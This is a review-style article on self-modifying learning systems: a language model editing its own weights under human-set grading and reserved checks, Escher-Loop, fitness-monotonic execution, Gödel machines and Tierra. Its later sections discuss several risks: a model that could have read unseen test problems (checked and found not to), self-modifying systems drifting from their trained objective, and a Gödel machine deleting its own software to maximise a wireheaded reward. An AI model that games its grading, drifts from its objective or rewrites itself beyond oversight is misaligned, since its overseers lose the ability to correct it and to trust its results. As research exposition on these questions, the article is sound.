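Before a session, the model answers 256 practice problems and a program grades the answers. An answer is correct only if the model finishes its reasoning within a token limit and its final result matches the reference. In each turn of the session, the model can run Python code that reads or replaces weights, answer practice problems with or without its current edit, or read its hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. It has 20 test runs and 200 code runs.

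The Python session disables gradients and rejects code that runs an optimizer. It also rejects edits to the layers that turn words into vectors and back, and edits that only multiply a whole weight matrix by a constant, since these would act like a change in how randomly the model picks words.

One of the supplied helper functions weakens whatever a layer writes in one direction:

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^\top W$$

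Here $W$ is a matrix whose output the layer adds to the hidden state, and $u$ is a unit vector. With $u = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a layer that would have added (10, 4) now adds (9.5, 4).

The 27-billion-parameter model had a limit of 4,096 tokens in the session that produced its first submitted edit. It had run out of tokens on 80.5% of the practice problems, but 96% of its finished answers were correct, so it concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and tried to remove the difference in two late layers, where the difference was large. Most of its tests showed that this did harm. It then turned to layer 8, averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of the direction between the two averages.

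To test an edit, the model requests a paired test, in which the edited and unedited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Let $g^1_{ij}$ be 1 if the edited model's $j$th answer to problem $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $g^0_{ij}$ the same for the unedited model. With $m$ problems and $n$ answers to each, the estimated gain is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g^1_{ij} - g^0_{ij}\big)$$

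If the unedited model gets one of three answers right and the edited model gets two, that problem contributes $d_i = 1/3$. The test also gives a standard error, based on how much $d_i$ varies between problems. Pairing removes the variation caused by differences in problem difficulty.

The layer-8 edit scored higher in three paired tests, by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points. These results are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because each test included all the problems from the one before. Fan and colleagues then ran their own paired test on 490 problems that had not been used in any session, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which just passed the significance threshold they had set in advance.

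### A check on reserved problems

The larger gains came from a later protocol, which sets aside 300 practice problems that the model can neither read nor use. After the model chooses an edit, the framework tests it once on 256 of these problems and reports the result. The model then submits or withdraws the edit. The model can also compare up to four edits in one test run.

Fan and colleagues report all of the first eight sessions run under this protocol. The sessions differed only in the random seed for the model's replies. In three of them, the model rejected every edit it tried. The other five reached the check.

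| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction reversed and enlarged in the last layer | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 5 | Decay setting raised by 0.5 in one layer | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay setting lowered by 0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

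The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 is within the noise. Two sessions under an earlier version of the protocol ended without a submitted edit.

The check predicted the final result only roughly. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the check, with a standard error of 1.2, but in the final test one was nearly useless and the other was the best of all. The check also used the 4,096-token limit, so it measured a somewhat different ability from the final test. It did stop the model from submitting two edits with no measurable benefit.

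Each of the eight sessions started from the same base weights and had no information about the others. Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose each time a submitted edit replaced the last one, but three independent results come out in rising order one time in six. If session 8 had come first, the same rule would have replaced its edit with a worse one.

### Where the 6.6 points came from

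Session 8's edit changed the linear-attention layers, which make up three quarters of the model's 64 layers and are fast-weight memories of the delta-rule family. By the model's own account, raising these layers' time-step bias makes the memories decay faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Session 2's edit subtracted five times the component along a measured direction, leaving −4 times the original component.

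Both edits worked mainly by helping the model finish more of its answers. The base model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers, compared with 28.8% after session 2's edit and 26.1% after session 8's. Dividing the correct answers by the finished ones gives about 86% in all three cases, so the edits did not make finished answers more accurate. This is still a real improvement, because the task forbade the model from making itself stop early, and an edit that cut reasoning short would probably have lowered the 86%.

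The size of the gain probably depends on the token limit. Only 5.6% of the base model's answers were stuck in a loop when they ran out of tokens, so many of the others might have finished with a higher limit. Fan and colleagues don't report testing a higher limit.

Their other controls are careful. They fixed the problems and the statistical test in advance, and the results held when they excluded the few unseen problems that repeated a practice problem. They also retested the problems that only the edited model had solved in both runs of a preliminary test, using 16 new seeds. All seven from session 8 held up.

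They did not compare the model's edits with random ones or with a simple automatic search. Session 8's edit adds one number to every setting of a certain type, so a short program that tried a few numbers for each type might have found it. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison on a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, which chose from a menu of simple edits. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best model from random search scored 32.8% and the best from self-editing 31.9%. On the harder MATH500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search with the same budget found no improvement. Results from such a small model may not carry over to a 27-billion-parameter one that measures its hidden states before it edits, but they show how much can be achieved by selecting among random edits.

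### Smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The 2-billion-parameter model never made an edit, and nine in ten of its code runs failed. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights. The edited version solved nothing in any of the 17 paired tests, but the model kept adding edits until the end of the session, when it withdrew them all. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so its tests could not reveal any damage. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero.

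Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale, but the evidence is thin. Each smaller model has only one complete session, and the largest model succeeded under different conditions. The smaller models worked with a limit of 16,384 tokens, which makes every test slow. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, withdrew its edit under the same limit and submitted one only after Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096.

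Small models can also benefit from editing their own weights if something else judges the edits. In the experiments of Ling and colleagues, a fixed program tested each proposal and discarded most of them. In the best result, the tiny model's GSM8K score rose from 11.8% to 62.2%. The smaller models in the sessions of Fan and colleagues mainly lacked the ability to run an experiment and act on the result.

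### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit may fail to improve a model because the edit was poor or because the weights contained nothing an edit could fix. To separate these possibilities, Fan and colleagues created a known fault in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's usual spread. The copy solved none of 200 unseen problems, while the original solved 58.5%. The undamaged original edited the copy, so the model was not repairing itself. It had no information about the fault except that some values were corrupt.

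The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 163 in the others. The model limited every weight in the damaged matrix to 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 matrices from the early layers. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems. It would have solved 55.0% with only the change to the damaged matrix, so the model found the fault but lost much of the benefit by also changing undamaged matrices. The repair also raised the copy's accuracy on image tasks from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original.

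The repair didn't recover the lost values. The damaged rows still contained noise and were about ten times as large as before. But when Fan and colleagues chose the strength of the damage, they found that noise 20 times the usual spread left accuracy unchanged, and the model's limit reduced the noise to about half that level. So the fault was unusually easy to see and fix, although the three smaller models all failed to repair theirs.

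### One step of self-modification

During a session, the model that writes the edits always runs on its base weights, and its edits affect only the test runs. The next session starts from the base weights, without the earlier edit or any record of it. An edit that made the model better at editing would therefore never improve its later edits. The experiment demonstrates only single steps of self-modification, and Fan and colleagues leave further rounds to future work.

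In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model wrote eight candidate edits in each of five generations. A program graded the candidates on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one into the weights if it improved the score. The edited model then wrote the next candidates. Scores on the hidden problems rose by 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points over the five generations. On separate test problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

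So a model can keep editing itself after its weights have changed, but these gains show no sign of compounding. Ling and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing a model that edits itself with one whose editor keeps the original weights. On GSM8K, the model with the frozen editor did about as well on average.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people set the task, chose the problems and reference answers, and wrote the grading program, the limits and the reserved check. The model chose what to change and which practice problems to test it on. It also made the final decision to submit or withdraw, which gave it some control over selection that none of the networks in the earlier sections had. But its instructions told it to submit an edit only if the edit clearly reduced the failure found at the start and did not significantly lower accuracy. The model had no control over the grades.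 In the early sessions nothing prevented its code from opening other files, so Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs and found none that had opened an unseen problem. They sealed the Python session in the later protocol.

### Escher-Loop: optimizers that rewrite one another

Another way to connect the steps is to keep the language model's weights fixed and let the model rewrite the program that directs it. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) maintains two populations of programs. Task programs solve a concrete problem, such as packing circles into a square. Optimizer programs assemble a prompt from several existing task programs and their scores, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, responds with a new task program. Since an optimizer is also a program, another optimizer can be applied to it in the same way.

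It is easy to score a task program, because a fixed evaluator runs it and measures the result. Optimizers are harder to compare. One that worked on poor early programs had plenty of room for improvement, while one that came later had little. Each round of Escher-Loop therefore compares optimizers on the same material:

1. Pick several optimizers and a set of task programs, favouring those with high ranks.
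2. Have each optimizer produce a new task program from the same set, and score the new programs with the evaluator.
3. Treat every pair of optimizers as a match, won by the one whose program scored higher, and update their ratings.
4. Pick a leading optimizer, have it write a new optimizer from several existing ones, and give the newcomer a starting rating based on theirs.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a win counts for more against a stronger opponent. Optimizers start at 1,200, and a match can change a rating by at most 32 points. Under the standard Elo formula, a match between equally rated optimizers moves 16 points from the loser to the winner. An optimizer rated 1,400 gains about 8 points for beating one rated 1,200, but loses about 24 if it is beaten. The ratings take almost no extra computation, because the evaluator has to score the new task programs anyway.

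An optimizer's rating thus depends only on how well it improves task programs. As in fitness-monotonic execution, an optimizer gets no credit for the success of its offspring, which here are the optimizers it writes.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on three geometry problems with a budget of 10 million tokens per problem. The table shows the average best score for two of them, as a fraction of a reference value from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolving system. The kissing number problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, here in 11 dimensions. The circle problem is to fit 26 circles in a square with the largest total radius.

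| Method | Kissing number | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written optimizer | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| Best evolved optimizer, frozen | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| 50 hand-picked optimizers, never rewritten | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Evolving optimizers, all ratings equal | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Evolving optimizers, random ratings | 0.739 | 0.964 |
| Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

On the kissing number problem, Escher-Loop was clearly ahead, with a score corresponding to about 571 spheres, compared with 466 for the hand-written optimizer. Without meaningful ratings, the evolving optimizers did little better than the hand-written one, or worse. On circle packing, the fixed pool of 50 did as well as Escher-Loop. The third problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that no three form a small triangle. The hand-written optimizer reached high scores quickly on it, but Escher-Loop ended slightly higher.

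The best programs from any run matched the reference values on circle packing and the triangle problem but fell short on the kissing number, with 582 spheres against the reference value of 593. Escher-Loop searched better than the fixed methods it competed with, but it did not meaningfully improve on known results.

The evolved optimizers contain recognizable search strategies. One counts consecutive rounds without progress and, after four, shows the language model six varied programs and none of the top-scoring ones. Freezing the best optimizer preserved about four fifths of the advantage on the kissing number problem. The comparison favored the frozen optimizer, because its budget didn't include the tokens spent evolving it. On the triangle problem, it did worse than the hand-written optimizer.

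These comparisons support evolving the optimizers, at least on the kissing number, but they don't isolate the benefit of having optimizers rewrite one another. The hand-picked pool is a poor control because it did much worse on the kissing number than a single hand-written optimizer. A closer control would keep the ratings and the evolving population but have the original hand-written optimizer write every new optimizer. If that version did as well, the gain would come from selection among varied optimizers rather than from having better optimizers write the next ones.

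Unlike an edit in Fan and colleagues' sessions, a rewritten optimizer can write its successors, so improvements may compound. But the same Gemini model still writes every new program, and its weights never change. People also wrote the evaluator, the rating formula and the loop that decides which optimizer runs next, and the optimizers cannot edit any of them.

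## Whether the fixed target disappears or moves into selection

Most self-referential systems have some part that they cannot change, such as Escher-Loop's evaluator. This makes "no outer optimizer" ambiguous. It can mean that no fixed procedure produces the changes, or that no fixed score is used to evaluate them.

The table compares the main systems by the four things that people may fix.

| System | Starting values | Variation rule | Selection rule | Score |
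|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of optimizers | People choose them | Gradient descent with learned step sizes | Newest weights always replace the old | Loss on the task |
| Self-referential weight matrix | Gradient descent finds them | The matrix's own updates, in a fixed form | Newest weights always replace the old | Loss or reward set by people, used in training |
| Success-story algorithm | People choose them | The learner's own instructions | Undo changes not followed by faster reward | Outside reward |
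| Fitness-monotonic execution | Random | The network's own updates, in a fixed form | More running time for higher scores | Outside reward |
| Population-Based Meta Learning | People choose them | Noise whose size offspring inherit | Low scorers lose their share of the population faster | Outside score, which may shift |
| Ten self-training optimizers | Random | Optimizers update one another, using supplied gradients | Pairwise comparison on 100 tasks | Loss on tasks that people chose |
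| Self-mutating hypernetworks | Random | Each parent's own mutations, plus slight fixed noise | The best third survives | Outside reward |
| Yom's proposal | Any state | Fixed, partly random laws of motion | Copy the variant that does best later | Outside reward |
| Self-rewriting language model | Ordinary pretraining | The model's own code | The model submits or withdraws its edit, under instructions | Graded mathematics answers |
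| Escher-Loop | A pretrained language model and hand-written optimizers | Optimizer programs and the language model | Ratings from head-to-head matches | Fixed evaluator |

The variation rules differ most, ranging from plain gradient descent to a model that writes code. People supplied the score in every row.

### Whether selection counts as an optimizer

Kirsch and Schmidhuber base their case for removal on the normal role of an optimizer, which is to define how a solution changes in response to feedback. Adam, for example, uses a formula to turn a gradient into a change for every weight. Fitness-monotonic execution (FME) only decides which networks run, and the networks generate the changes. Kirsch adds that this difference matters in practice because the system can never modify its top level. Any bias that designers build into that level is permanent, and a standard evolutionary algorithm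 used there would be too, so Kirsch wants the top level to be as simple as possible.

FME's top level chooses which of at most 10,000 networks to run next. By a rough calculation, that choice conveys at most $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, whereas a gradient step on a single layer of one of these networks would supply 3,200 separate numbers. Thirteen bits per run can't specify a change to thousands of weights, so the details must come from the networks themselves and from chance.

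However, the definition does not fit hill climbing well. People usually call hill climbing an optimizer, yet its random noise ignores feedback, which matters only when the algorithm picks the winner. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's hill-climbing baseline used the same selection scheme as FME, so if that baseline is an optimizer, FME replaces the optimizer's random noise but keeps its selection step. Kirsch's thesis leaves open, as a semantic question, whether FME is a minimal, gradient-free meta-optimizer.

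FME moves the target from the variation rule into selection. The score shapes each change in gradient descent, whereas in FME it determines which of the changed networks get more running time. If somebody swapped the rewards of the two bandit arms, FME would find networks that pull the other arm, without any edit to the networks or the selection scheme.

Metz and colleagues' diagram of their ten optimizers fits this reading, since it shows population-based training as a separate layer of learning.

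Yom states more explicitly what stays fixed. The framework consists of laws of motion for the network's weights and activations, a reward function, and a training algorithm. The networks can't rewrite the laws, which Yom presents as an advantage. In the usual alternative, a separate trainable policy decides how a model's weights change, and nothing the model learns can improve that policy. Without a separate policy, any knowledge about how to learn has to be part of the network's own changing state, where it can influence the network's mutations. The outer loop still exists, but it is much smaller than usual because it has only two timescales to tune. Yom acknowledges offering little guidance on how to devise a good reward function.

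The claim of removal is therefore partly right about the variation rule, although people still fix the form of the updates. It is wrong about the score, which remains in all of these systems.

### Selecting for later scores

There is a position between removal and relocation. A fixed score doesn't fully determine what selection favours, because, as Frans and Witkowski point out, a genome's survival in a large population also depends on how its descendants score. Suppose that a lineage's share of the population is multiplied in each generation by a factor $w(s_t)$, which rises with the lineage's score $s_t$. After $T$ generations, its share is proportional to

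$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} w(s_t)$$

Selection therefore favours lineages with a large sum of $\log w(s_t)$ over all $T$ generations, although nobody wrote that sum into the program. The sum depends on how a lineage's mutations turn out, which the current generation's score doesn't measure.

The same score can also favour different traits under different selection rules. In Frans and Witkowski's two-number world, where the score was always $X$, the mutation size $R$ climbed steadily only when many lineages survived.

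But if the score were reversed so that a low $X$ won, a large $R$ would be just as useful and should rise as before, because mutations are as likely to lower $X$ as to raise it. The population would again become able to change quickly, and would use that ability to lower $X$. Selection over generations can produce an ability that nobody specified, but the score still determines what the population uses it for.

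So the effective target differs from the immediate score, but people can redirect it by changing one line of code. It is also not always a better target. In Avida, it favoured mutation rates much too low for long-term adaptation.

### The Gödel machine and its utility function

To get rid of the fixed score, a system would need some power over it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical design that has such power. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for rewrites. Its goal is to maximize a utility function, typically the reward that it can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

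$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete internal state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward it receives at time $\tau$. The expectation $E_\mu$ averages over the ways in which the environment might respond. The initial software contains axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the software itself. The machine then works as follows:

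1. A problem solver, which may be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the environment.
2. Meanwhile, a proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof.
3. The proof has to establish the target theorem, which states that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. When the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine runs the rewrite.

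Leaving the software as it is means continuing the search, which might find an even better rewrite later. A proof of the target theorem must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The proof also covers all the later self-modifications that the rewrite affects, so a rewrite that made them worse would fail the same test. The design therefore needs only one meta-level instead of a series of them.

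The machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left, spends a tenth of them evaluating a complicated utility function, and earns half a unit of reward in each of the others, for an expected total of 450. A simpler function that led to the same actions and took no time to evaluate would raise the total to 500, so the machine could adopt it. Switching to a function that awarded a million points for doing nothing would earn no reward under the old function, so no valid proof could support the switch.

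This gives the machine very little freedom over its goal. It can restate the goal, or adopt another goal as a means to the original one. Since every proof also covers later rewrites, the original function continues to govern the machine however often the software changes, provided the axioms are true.

A Gödel machine can't simply write itself a high reward. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a rewrite may change everything except the clock and the inputs from the environment, which the hardware reserves. The paper also adapts the Gödel machine to its own self-improving program, where the utility function and the axioms are read-only data supplied from outside.

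Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version of the target theorem, in which a rewrite only has to be at least as good as leaving the software alone. The machine could then move between versions with equal utility, so anything that doesn't affect utility could change.

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited resources can't adopt improvements whose benefit it can't prove. Search time is probably the bigger obstacle in practice. The initial searcher gives each proof-generating program $w$ a prior probability $P(w)$ and works in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program with a probability of at least $2^{-i}$ for $2^i P(w)$ steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. Finding a proof takes roughly the running time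 of the program that generates it, divided by that program's probability.

If the language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of $10^{-20}$. If that program produces a proof in 1,000 steps, the search would take about $10^{23}$ steps to find the proof. The machine can speed up its own searcher, but it first has to find a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

### Scores and selection functions from within

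FME has no proofs, but its reward could still come from inside the system. Kirsch's experiments used a fixed reward from the environment, and Kirsch concedes in the thesis that open-ended self-improvement would need a system to generate its own. One suggestion is artificial curiosity, which rewards a system for progress in learning about its environment. People would no longer choose the task, but they would still have to write the formula that defines progress and turns it into reward.

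Kirsch also suggests using computing resources as the reward. Networks in FME would then compete directly for running time, without a separate score. The payoff could also level off, because organisms that have found a niche may not need to become fitter. This would leave room for more varied networks, including some that are only good enough. Kirsch tested none of these ideas.

Frans and Witkowski propose that a genome could carry its own selection function. This function might favour diverse offspring instead of letting only the highest-scoring ones survive. They expect that the extra exploration could lead to higher scores in the long run. But an inherited selection function can only filter the offspring of its own lineage. If one lineage selects for diversity and another for score, and they share a world with limited room, some further rule has to determine how much room each gets. If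 that rule uses the score, the inherited selection functions will themselves evolve towards whatever raises the score.

*Selecting for Selection* (2021) learns a selection function, but it uses a conventional outer loop. The function evolves for 10,000 iterations, with 20 copies evaluated each time, and only the finished function is used to select parents in an ordinary genetic algorithm. People chose the outer loop's aim, which was to balance adaptation to a task against diversity. The outer loop therefore still relies on a hand-written selection rule, although the genetic algorithm no longer does.

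### Survival without a score

Tierra, a virtual world built by the biologist Tom Ray, has no hand-written score. As *Models of Extinction* describes it, Tierra starts with an ancestor program that copies itself, and the programs compete for processor time and memory. Some evolved to help one another reproduce, while others became parasites that steal resources from their neighbours. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that tens of thousands of different programs can emerge from a single ancestor.

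In ordinary evolutionary algorithms, even the self-mutating hypernetworks, an outside program controls the birth and death of individuals. Ray wanted organisms to reproduce themselves because a simulator that controls reproduction must contain the selection criterion in advance. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes Ray's objection that organisms under such a simulator are not free to "invent their own fitness functions".

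Survival is still a criterion for every program in Tierra, though, and people built the world in which the programs have to survive. *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* puts the word "natural" in quotation marks when it describes selection in such systems, because the user-specified environment dictates the selection. The paper considers "internal" selection a more accurate term and calls selection by a fitness function "external". *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* reports a similar objection from Thomas Miconi and others, who argue that the programmer always has to design some aspects of reproduction in advance.

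The reply is that nobody specified beforehand what it would take to survive. This is a real difference, because competition between organisms can produce patterns that no fixed score can. Suppose program A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. No fixed score can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. A single number also can't predict how well a parasite will do, because a parasite that thrives among hosts may die out without them.

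So survival in Tierra isn't just another fixed score. But people still fixed a great deal, and choices such as the programming language can determine whether selection begins at all. *Computational Life* (2024) reports experiments that started with random programs that could not copy themselves, in several simple computing environments with no explicit measure of fitness. Self-replicating programs tended to arise anyway through random interactions and self-modification, even without background mutation. In one minimal language, however, none has appeared so far, although self-replicators are possible in it.

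It is also hard to direct a system toward a particular task without a score. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) reports that organisms evolved more efficient learning without explicit guidance, purely because selection favoured those ready to reproduce sooner. This is the closest of these systems to learning to learn without a score. But the result depends on a world in which better learning leads to earlier reproduction, and most tasks that people care about don't link the two.

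*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* proposes to create the connection by turning tasks into environments where organisms must survive, forage or do both. If a program can eat only while it balances a pole, pole balancing is again the target, set by whoever arranged the food.

### Drift from the trained objective

Even a score that a system can't alter may lose its influence if the system keeps changing after people stop scoring it. Irie and colleagues raise this concern about the self-referential weight matrix, which keeps rewriting itself after training. They cite Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who described in 2019 how a trained system might pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on.

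Training on short sequences could leave this problem uncorrected. Suppose each self-modification has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently turning the matrix away from its objective. Over a training sequence of 150 steps, the matrix would have a 98.5% chance of keeping its objective, so reducing the loss would do little to make it more reliable. Over 100,000 steps, that chance would fall to about 0.005%. Resetting the matrix at the start of every episode limits this kind of damage.

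If drift lowers a quantity that people measure, they can train against it, as with catastrophic forgetting. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie and colleagues note that a network that forgets one task while learning another can often do well on both if it trains on them together. Such a network has enough capacity, so they attribute the forgetting to the learning algorithm, which treats each task separately and ignores the effect on earlier ones. Adding accuracy on old tasks to the outer loss greatly reduced the forgetting. They suggest that one might also measure whether a system uses its earlier experience to learn faster, but an outer loss can include such a quantity only after somebody has thought of it.

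Some differences between systems don't affect the score. In a bandit task where only the left arm gives a reward, one network may pull left because it follows the reward, while another pulls left whatever happens. Both get a perfect score, so selection on that score can't favor the network that learns. Their scores would differ if the reward moved to the right arm. A fixed score can correct a fault only if the test situations expose it, and a system that keeps modifying itself may later behave in ways that those situations never revealed.

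FME and the success-story algorithm have an advantage here because they keep measuring reward as long as the system runs. In a 2023 system by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, a language model writes code to improve its own functioning. According to Kirsch, nothing guarantees that these self-modifications increase the reward, because they depend entirely on the language model's behaviour. FME doesn't guarantee improvement either, but it gives less running time to versions that score worse. So although Kirsch wants the fixed top level to be as small as possible, that level also limits harmful self-modifications.

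Ren and colleagues draw a related lesson from EURISKO's dependence on its human user. They think modern agents still lack internal evaluation signals and verification procedures robust enough to replace a human in that role.

Better measurement does not help if the score itself is wrong. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine earns the most reward by repeating a single action that stimulates a pleasure centre, as fast as possible and forever. A Gödel machine in such an environment may delete most of its slower software, including its proof searcher. This would count as an improvement under its utility function, but the machine could then no longer search for further rewrites.
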